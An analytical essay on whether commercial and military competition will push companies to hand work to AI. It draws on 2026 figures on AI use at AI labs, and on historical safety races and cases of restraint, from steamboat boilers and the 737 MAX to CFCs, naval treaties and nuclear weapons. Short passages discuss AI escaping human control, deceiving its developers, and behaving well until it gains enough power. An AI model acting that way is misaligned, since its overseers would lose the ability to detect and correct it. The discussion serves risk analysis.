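### How much work has AI taken over?

There is better evidence that companies hand work to AI when it becomes good enough. AI developers are a useful case because they have the newest systems and compete intensely. In June 2026, The Next Web reported Anthropic's claim that its AI model, Claude, writes 80% of its own code (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August.

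People still direct much of this work. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that can take on tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the tasks are well defined and the system works under human direction. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

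Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. This doesn't fit the story of the advertising company very well, where people delegate more because they have stopped paying attention, since the Claude Code users who delegated the most were the ones best able to judge the work.

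AI systems may come to do more of the planning as well as the execution. Anthropic also tested Claude on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If this trend continues, companies will have less reason to keep people for planning.

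AI can do a large share of a company's work without giving the company an equally large advantage. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that the company nevertheless did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. By that estimate, a rival that used no AI would need less than twice as long to do the same research. That is a serious handicap in a race where the leaders are months apart, though a company with a secure position might survive it.

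These figures also don't show that competition is the cause, since a monopolist would also hire a cheaper and faster worker. Competition matters when a company would rather keep people in charge but can't do so without falling behind its competitors. OpenAI may be in a similar position. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in the same weekend that OpenAI described this acceleration, its chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

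War would put more pressure on people to delegate to AI. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI if they give it more autonomy, but who are certain to lose the war if they don't and the enemy does. They might well accept the risk. The numbers are invented, and real commanders would seldom be certain of defeat, but the example doesn't assume that the AI starts out selfish, only that it is unreliable and that the commanders fear the enemy.

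### Losing influence to obedient machines

The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe could come about through delegation alone, without any AI misbehaving. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do largely because both depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she has money to spend because someone needs her work.

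If AI did most of this work, wages would stop being people's main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. Expecting AI to take over could speed up the change. If people expect AI to take over accountancy, students have little reason to train as accountants, and firms have little reason to train them. A few years later there are fewer good accountants, so firms need AI more than they otherwise would have.

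The same could happen in politics. A government that relies on taxes from workers has to keep them reasonably content, but if it relied on taxes from AI companies instead, it would have less need to give its citizens a say.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome from a severe one. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable, perhaps living on dividends or a basic income, but have less and less control over what the economy does. In *absolute disempowerment*, demand from AI activities drives up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

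The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from losing economic importance to losing political power. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have a lot of influence in most democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's labour. No modern country has tried to do without human labour, so there is little historical evidence to show who is right. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for a different reason, which is that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still better at planning, for example, companies would have a lasting reason to employ them.

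Delegating work to AI could also make selfish AI more likely, though it isn't evidence that AI is selfish. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI loses a reason to be helpful as it becomes able to recover from failures on its own. Boudry and Friederich trust domestication to prevent selfish AI only as long as people decide which systems get copied. A company could remove both protections by letting AI repair the data centres it runs on, design its successor and approve the release, whereas letting AI write advertisements removes neither.

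## When has commercial competition made engineered products less safe?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common. Their examples include American garment factories, meatpacking, mines, steamboats and early aviation. Companies in these industries could leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety, and customers or workers could not easily tell what was dangerous. They argue that once regulation makes companies bear those consequences, "the race goes away". Regulators can do this through inspections, liability for injuries, or safety labels and certificates.

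The argument that safety laws changed companies' incentives is consistent with most of the race premise, but it contradicts the last step, that no agreement or law will change the incentives in time. The argument is less reassuring the longer the laws took and the more people died before they passed.

### Steamboat boilers

In June 1816 part of a boiler blew off the steamboat *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio, and killed several of the crew. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 steamboats exploded on western rivers and 45 elsewhere in the country over the next three decades.

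Many people blamed steamboat boiler explosions on captains who raced each other, and Kentucky banned steamboat races in 1837 (Kentucky Historical Society, *Moments in Kentucky Legislative History*). But captains' everyday hurry to save time was probably more dangerous than racing. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi 1994) points out that boilers mostly exploded at or near docks. Captains kept making steam during stops because raising it again took time. On most early boats, the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal.

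In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing at least 150 people, and within three months Congress passed the first federal safety law. The law required boiler inspections every six months, but *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) explains why this did little good. The law did not define a sound boiler. It barred anyone with an interest in making steam engines from becoming an inspector, but boat owners still paid the inspectors $5 for each boiler certificate. Inspectors competed for this business, and captains could look for a lenient one in any port along their route.

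The penalties didn't work either. Negligent captains and engineers could face manslaughter charges, but juries were reluctant to convict. Prosecutors brought only eighteen cases in the first ten years and won nine, and six of those convicted later had their penalties reduced or cancelled. The law also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence. The Commissioner of Patents heard that this had driven responsible owners out of the business and left it to careless ones, though that may be exaggerated, since few people ever sued.

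Congress tried again in 1852, giving inspectors a fixed salary and requiring them to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. An inspector in one district could not cancel repairs that another had ordered. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. Some owners had asked for the licences. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the temptation to hire unqualified engineers may have put the owners in a prisoner's dilemma similar to that of the Staffordshire potters.

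Langlois and colleagues measured the effect of the two laws by estimating explosions per mile travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860, allowing for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law, while the 1852 law was associated with a fall of about 65 per cent in the explosion rate. When they used 1848 or 1850 instead of 1852 as the date of the change, the effect was no longer statistically significant, which makes it more likely that the 1852 law was responsible.

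But travel had been getting safer long before 1852. Explosions averaged about 44 per billion person-miles in the late 1820s and about 8 in the five years to 1852. Mechanics had built better gauges and a separate pump that kept working at the dock. If earlier trends had continued without the law, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual figure was about 2.2 in both years. So the law sped up an improvement that was already under way.

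Research may have helped as well. In the 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. Its investigators blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories. Few people on the rivers heard of the results until 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a report that quoted them at length. Langlois and colleagues think this research may have done more for safety than the regulations did.

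Standards rose while the boats competed, so this was not strictly a race to the bottom, but they rose too slowly to offset the growth in traffic. Passengers on the western rivers travelled about 31 million miles in 1825 and 1.4 billion in 1852. Although each mile was much safer, explosions rose from four to sixteen a year and deaths from 30 to 238.

### Inspectors who need customers

Garages in New York State have faced much the same incentives as the steamboat inspectors of 1838. The state requires cars to pass an emissions test, which private garages carry out for a regulated fee. A garage can't compete much on price, but it can attract customers by passing cars that should fail, and the pollution from those cars harms other people.

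*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at a higher rate and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Competitors were not assigned at random, so other differences between neighbourhoods may explain part of the pattern, but the loss of customers is direct evidence that strictness cost garages business.

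In this case, competition made the tests less strict because customers wanted to pass. A law that requires a test won't help much if the people being tested can choose the tester.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more fuel-efficient engines. Airlines ordered it in large numbers. In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of spending longer developing a new aircraft.

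The 737 MAX's engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time, and most pilots didn't know it existed. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation by Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It concluded that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule at the expense of safety. Training was a particular concern because airlines would save money if pilots could move from older 737s without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of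 $1 million a plane if regulators required such training.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. US federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the test. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because doing so could increase costs, certification work and training.

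The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, who depended on the company they were checking even more than the steamboat inspectors had. One of these employees approved the 2013 decision. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role reported "undue pressure".

It is harder to say how much of this was due to competition. Boeing had only one major rival, so even a market with few competitors can put pressure on safety. Boeing was also behind, which fits game models in which the weaker side takes more risk. But Airbus was competing just as hard and did not have a similar disaster. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blamed poor engineering assumptions, concealment and weak oversight. And the crashes cost Boeing far more than it could have saved on training, so the decision was bad for the company too. Competition gave Boeing a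 reason to hurry, but better managers could probably have built a safe plane under the same pressure.

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. After Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, the FAA allowed the plane to fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to train in a simulator. Congress also gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA limited production to 38 planes a month. Decades of heavy regulation had not permanently removed the competitive race in aviation, which returned when oversight weakened.

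### The Ford Pinto

The best-known story of a company trading lives for profit is probably the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford introduced in 1970 to compete with the Volkswagen Beetle and Japanese imports. Ford wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The fuel tank was behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it.

In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that the design of the Ford Pinto's fuel tank had caused at least 500 deaths by fire and that Ford had calculated it was cheaper to let people burn. The magazine had found a Ford memo that compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits. The improvement would cost $11 on each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. It would prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, as well as 180 serious injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires, for a total benefit of $49.5 million.

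Gary Schwartz, a law professor, argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that people had misunderstood the memo. It was about fuel leaking in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it covered vehicles sold by the whole American industry. Ford had written it for the federal safety regulator in response to a proposed rule, using the regulator's own value of $200,000 for a life. Ford did not use the memo to design the Pinto.

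Schwartz also questioned how unusual the car was. The regulator had found 27 deaths in Pinto fires after rear collisions, far fewer than 500. The Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, many of which had the tank in the same place. But Schwartz did not clear Ford completely, because the Pinto did worse than average in fires after rear collisions and Ford had turned down cheap changes that would have made the tank safer.

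His version makes the Pinto weaker evidence that Ford was unusually wicked, but better evidence for a structural explanation. If several manufacturers sold cars with similar dangers, replacing Ford's managers would not have helped much. A federal standard for rear collisions took effect for 1977 models and, like a ban on lead in paint, applied to every manufacturer. Ford recalled about 1.5 million older cars in 1978 after the regulator found a defect.

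### Poorer airlines and safer skies

We can't tell from individual disasters how often competition reduces safety. A broader study, the economist Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profitability the year before. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and near-accidents, especially if they were small. This supports the idea that companies with little financial slack cut back on safety. But profits are an imperfect measure of competition, since a badly managed airline may lose money and maintain its planes poorly for the same reason.

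The airline accident rate kept falling after 1978, when the United States stopped controlling fares and routes, even though new airlines entered the market and many old ones went bankrupt. If competition were the main influence on safety, flying should have become more dangerous. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reis Torres, 2024) estimates that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes.

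Airlines have unusually good reasons to be careful. A crash kills their own customers and staff, it is widely reported, and passengers can easily switch to another airline. Independent investigators work out what happened and tell the whole industry. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the slogan "Anybody's accident is everybody's accident" from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American crashes.

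Companies that run nuclear power stations similarly learned from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that an accident at one reactor could turn the public against all of them. Within the year, American operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and share lessons. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000.

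Most of these operators were regional monopolies at first, so they could cooperate without helping a rival. From the late 1990s, however, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest before and after the sales. The sold reactors produced more electricity, and their safety records did not worsen and may have improved. This is probably because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so owners who want profits also want to avoid the faults that cause shutdowns.

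Hausman could measure only fairly common events, not the chance of a meltdown. Still, the two worst nuclear power accidents are hard to blame on commercial competition, and they show that organisations can neglect safety without rivals. A Soviet ministry ran Chernobyl, and a company with a near-monopoly in its region ran Fukushima.

### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four self-driving car developers to argue that AI companies can profit from being careful. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, expanded cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was more aggressive. Tesla's critics accuse it of testing unfinished software on its customers, and Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously poor safety culture. When the essay appeared in early 2025, Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to close and Uber had sold its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think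 safety partly explains these outcomes.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona, and Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020. In San Francisco in October 2023, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's service in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

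Waymo's lead has grown since then. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, and investors valued it at $126 billion. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles of driving, Waymo's own researchers found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers. But in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

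Tesla fits less well with the argument that carelessness hurts a company financially. It began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car, and by early 2026 its service was still much smaller than Waymo's. In August 2025 a Miami jury found it partly responsible for a 2019 death and ordered it to pay about $243 million. But Tesla was worth more than $1 trillion by the end of that year, so its accidents had not yet cost it enough to support the argument.

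The law may explain some of the difference. A company needs a revocable state permit to run cars without drivers in California. Most Teslas have a human driver who is legally responsible for the car, so Tesla could sell its software across the country without such a permit. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation played "a small but helpful role". Its role looks larger in Cruise's case, because the injured woman was not a customer and the state, rather than the market, took the cars off the road.

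Four companies are also too few to tell whether safety led to success or the other way round. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and has had a rich parent company ever since, so it could afford to wait, while Cruise was trying to catch up. Waymo may have been careful because it was ahead, in which case its example would not show that a company in second place can be careful and still succeed.

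Competition has also made it harder for these companies to learn from each other. Issues in Science and Technology describes a "privatization of learning", in which each company keeps its data and software secret. Airlines can learn from each other's crashes, but because of this secrecy, a self-driving company may not learn about a problem until one of its own cars crashes.

### Social media

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media has gone differently. TikTok's success with videos chosen by an algorithm pushed its competitors to rely more on such recommendations. Critics blame these systems for many harms, including damage to teenagers' mental health. Neither the market nor regulators did much to slow the companies down.

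The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives two reasons. The first is that when a car hits someone, people know at once which company made it and that company's reputation suffers, whereas it is very hard to tell whether an app caused a teenager's depression, and researchers still disagree about the effect on teenagers in general. The second is that transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people did not think manufacturers were responsible for safety.

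Governments have since begun to act. Australia banned children under 16 from having accounts on major platforms in December 2025, and the first American trials over claims that platforms had addicted children began in early 2026. By then, a generation of teenagers had grown up with Instagram, which launched in 2010. The history of social media is consistent with the view that regulation can end a race, but it shows that the race can last long enough to affect most of the people it might harm.

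### What made the difference?

Four conditions help to explain why competitors became careful in some industries sooner than in others.

| Product | Who bears the harm? | Can people trace the cause? | How soon do failures show? | What could regulators do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838–52 | Passengers and crew | Partly | At once | Very little |
| Emissions tests | Anyone who breathes the air | Hardly ever | After years | Punish garages they catch |
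| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers and crew, then Boeing | Yes | Within two years | Ground the plane |
| Cruise's cars | Mostly other road users | Yes | At once | Suspend the permit |
| Social media | Users and their families | Researchers disagree | After years | Little until recently |

People sometimes take careless risks even when they could be among the victims. Steamboat engineers worked close to the boilers and were often among the dead when one exploded. Many did not understand why boilers exploded, and they had probably made the same stop many times without an accident. AI developers who could die from their own mistakes might be careless for the same reasons.

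A regulator's power to stop a product seems to matter most in these cases, but its effect depends on the other conditions. California could act against Cruise within weeks because the harm was visible and a video showed what the car had done. No equivalent video exists for a harmful social media feed. A regulator that relies on the company for information, as the FAA did, may also not use the power it has.

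AI can make the cause of a failure harder to trace, even when the failure is obvious. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The highway patrol first blamed the lorry driver, and a federal agency then found that Brown should have been watching the road. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the National Transportation Safety Board established that the car had not detected the lorry but lacked the data to find out why.

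Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They accept that regulators could act too late if companies adopted AI very quickly, but in early 2025 they saw no examples of rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence has since changed, at least in software, where Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by 2026. Fast growth can outpace regulation, as it did with steamboats, whose traffic increased more than fortyfold before Congress passed an effective law.

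### If the first accident is irreversible

Most of these remedies came after people had died. By one estimate that Langlois and colleagues cite, steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848, before Congress passed an effective law. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash. Society could learn from these accidents because each one left nearly everyone alive. If an AI system escaped human control and nobody could regain it, it would be too late to fix inadequate laws.

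Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They regard AI deceiving its developers as an engineering problem that developers can look for during testing and after release.

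There is some evidence that companies and regulators can act on safety problems before anyone dies. Nuclear operators learned a lot from shutdowns that hurt nobody. California has required permits for testing self-driving cars since 2014, before one had killed anyone, and Cruise lost its permits over a nonfatal injury.

Warnings help only if people pass them on and act on them. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated by mistake on the same plane during another flight. A third pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would disable the system, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warning messages but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not know what had saved the plane. After the crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the problem was not fixed. It let the model keep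 flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

A small failure also has to resemble the large one to help people prevent it. People would notice the problem with the paperclip robot early because it behaves badly whenever it can. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass every early test, and its owners would trust it with more power because of its record.

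None of this shows that a first AI catastrophe would be irreversible, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider such an accident highly speculative. But if one is possible, the industrial record offers little reassurance, because regulators would have to act on evidence that fell short of a disaster. Nuclear power comes closest to a precedent. American law required a licence for commercial reactors from 1954, three years before the first large one opened, but the bombs dropped on Japan had already shown how dangerous the technology could be.

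## When have rivals held back from a technology they could have built?

Molecular biologists held back in the 1970s before their work had hurt anyone. They had learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some feared this would create new germs. In July 1974 eleven leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until a conference could assess the danger.

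A case of restraint counts against the race premise only if those who held back were able to build the technology and gave up something valuable by not building it. The case is a better guide to AI if it also shows how they could detect cheating by a rival and how long the restraint lasted.

### The recombinant DNA pause

The alarm began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how the teacher of a summer course Mertz attended insisted that Berg stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz dropped the plan. The 1974 letter, which Berg organised, covered experiments that gave bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and experiments that linked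 DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that all scientists observed the pause, although many disliked it. Both had helped to organise the conference that followed, so they were not neutral. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume the research under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the riskiest permitted experiments needed airlocks and showers, and some also required bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of this research, so it could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules.

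The scientists gave up some months of work on part of a technology, and few laboratories could yet do that work. But the potential rewards were growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and a race to clone the gene for insulin soon followed. In early 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco used a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researchers discovered the breach on 4 February and kept working with the clones, which they later destroyed. An observer in a neighbouring laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

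Genentech won the race in 1978 with an artificial gene, partly because the NIH's rules did not apply to artificial genes. This loophole was fairly harmless, because the NIH was worried about unknown fragments of natural DNA and Genentech's method did not use any.

*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that private companies that took no federal money followed the rules voluntarily. But by late 1978 the NIH was relaxing them, because the danger looked much smaller than scientists had feared. The case shows that competing scientists can stop for a while because of a hypothetical risk, but not whether they would have kept to strict rules for decades with a large industry waiting to use the technology.

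### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Restraint has lasted longer in human cloning. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and dozens of countries then banned cloning people. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby since. These countries gave up very little, because few people wanted a clone and most cloned animal embryos died.

Heritable gene editing, which makes changes that later generations can inherit, has more obvious uses. *Trust in Science* compares scientists' call for a ban on it with the recombinant DNA pause, since both began with informal discussions, continued with a letter in a journal and led to a conference. But in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years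 in prison.

A fertility clinic that edits embryos looks much like one that doesn't. No inspector caught He Jiankui, and the world learned of the gene-edited twins only after their birth. Rival laboratories did not hurry to catch up with him, so fear of falling behind was not enough to end their restraint. They had little reason to follow him, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one.

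The temptation to edit embryos may be increasing. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that a newer technique may make it possible to engineer embryos. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) describes a New York startup, Origin Genomics, that aims to prove that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The ban has lasted without much commercial pressure, so its record is weak evidence of what will happen if such companies multiply.

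### Refrigerants and battleships

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were already profitable when governments restricted them. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to end almost all use by 1996.

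The Montreal Protocol changed the incentives as well as the rules. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from the early 1990s a fund helped poorer countries pay to phase them out. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had long resisted regulation, but it was developing substitutes and could expect to sell them once everyone had to switch.

Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring banned gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. The CFC ban is probably the best example of competitors giving up a valuable product for good, although the companies had substitutes to sell.

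In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, with lower limits for France and Italy. They agreed to this even though navies had no substitute for battleships and no higher government could enforce a limit. They scrapped dozens of ships and mostly stopped building new battleships. The treaty didn't provide for inspectors, but a battleship took years to build, and foreigners could usually see it in the shipyard.

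The limits on battleships lasted nearly fifteen years and saved governments a great deal of money. Some of the competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. Navies built many more of them until a second treaty in 1930. Japanese officers also resented their country's lower ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato* behind screens. At more than 60,000 tons, the ship was far above the treaty's limit of 35,000.

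If the race premise is about the next ten years, the Washington treaty is evidence that great powers can stop a race for that long. It is also evidence that they may resume the race once one of them decides the terms are unfair.

### The secret Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. The United States probably lost little by doing so, because germs were unreliable on a battlefield, the country already had nuclear weapons, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly have helped weaker countries.

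The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, took effect in March 1975. It now has 188 member states but no provisions for verification. Imperiale and Casadevall say this is partly because a weapons programme is hard to identify, since the same equipment can make vaccines.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the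 Americans were cheating too.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied while constraining bad actors. The Biological Weapons Convention did little to constrain the Soviet Union, which violated it on a large scale. But the United States doesn't seem to have lost anything important by complying, because the Soviet Union never used the weapons against it and nuclear weapons continued to deter an attack. Complying might have been disastrous if biological weapons had been as decisive as some people expect advanced AI to be.

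### Nuclear tests and nuclear arsenals

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union started again in 1961. In 1963 the three governments tried to ban all tests but could not agree on how to check suspicious underground tremors. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. They settled for banning only the tests that each side could detect from a distance, which were those in the air, under water and in space. All three kept testing underground and improving their weapons.

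A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests but has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Even so, in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion. The established nuclear powers could stop without giving up much, since they already had data from about two thousand tests.

The bomb's limited spread is a more serious challenge to determinism. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) counts nine today. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, reports that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden, for example, a neutral country near the Soviet Union, did years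 of research towards a bomb before giving up in the 1960s.

Many of the countries that held back had a powerful ally to protect them, or faced pressure from one. Inspections also helped to reassure their neighbours. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews agreements on several kinds of weapon and concludes that verification is essential, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that required it. But Iraq hid a bomb programme from inspectors until the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

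The United States and the Soviet Union did not hold back from building nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, but it intended to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that one group of researchers drew a lesson for AI from this, that rivals are unlikely to consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Japan objected to the naval ratio for a similar reason.

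### Rivals who were not racing

Sometimes a country has raced against a rival that had already decided not to race. Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein and other scientists urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), German leaders decided in June 1942 not to make an all-out effort, because their experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and because the leaders needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The American project was only then becoming a huge industrial effort, and in 1944 it used 0.4 per cent of the country's gross domestic product.

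Secrecy made it harder for each side to know what the other was doing, but it may also have slowed Germany. American scientists kept quiet about measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded that it wouldn't and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* quotes a judgement that the German programme might have been significantly different if its physicists had known the American results.

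The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Continuing the work after late 1944 is harder to defend, because Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but nearly everyone else stayed. By then the war with Japan had given the project another purpose, so it could continue without the fear of a German bomb.

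Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many experts believed that it was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The army and navy had doubted the gap all along. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later wrote that a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four intercontinental missiles, against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, but even 25 would have left the United States ahead.

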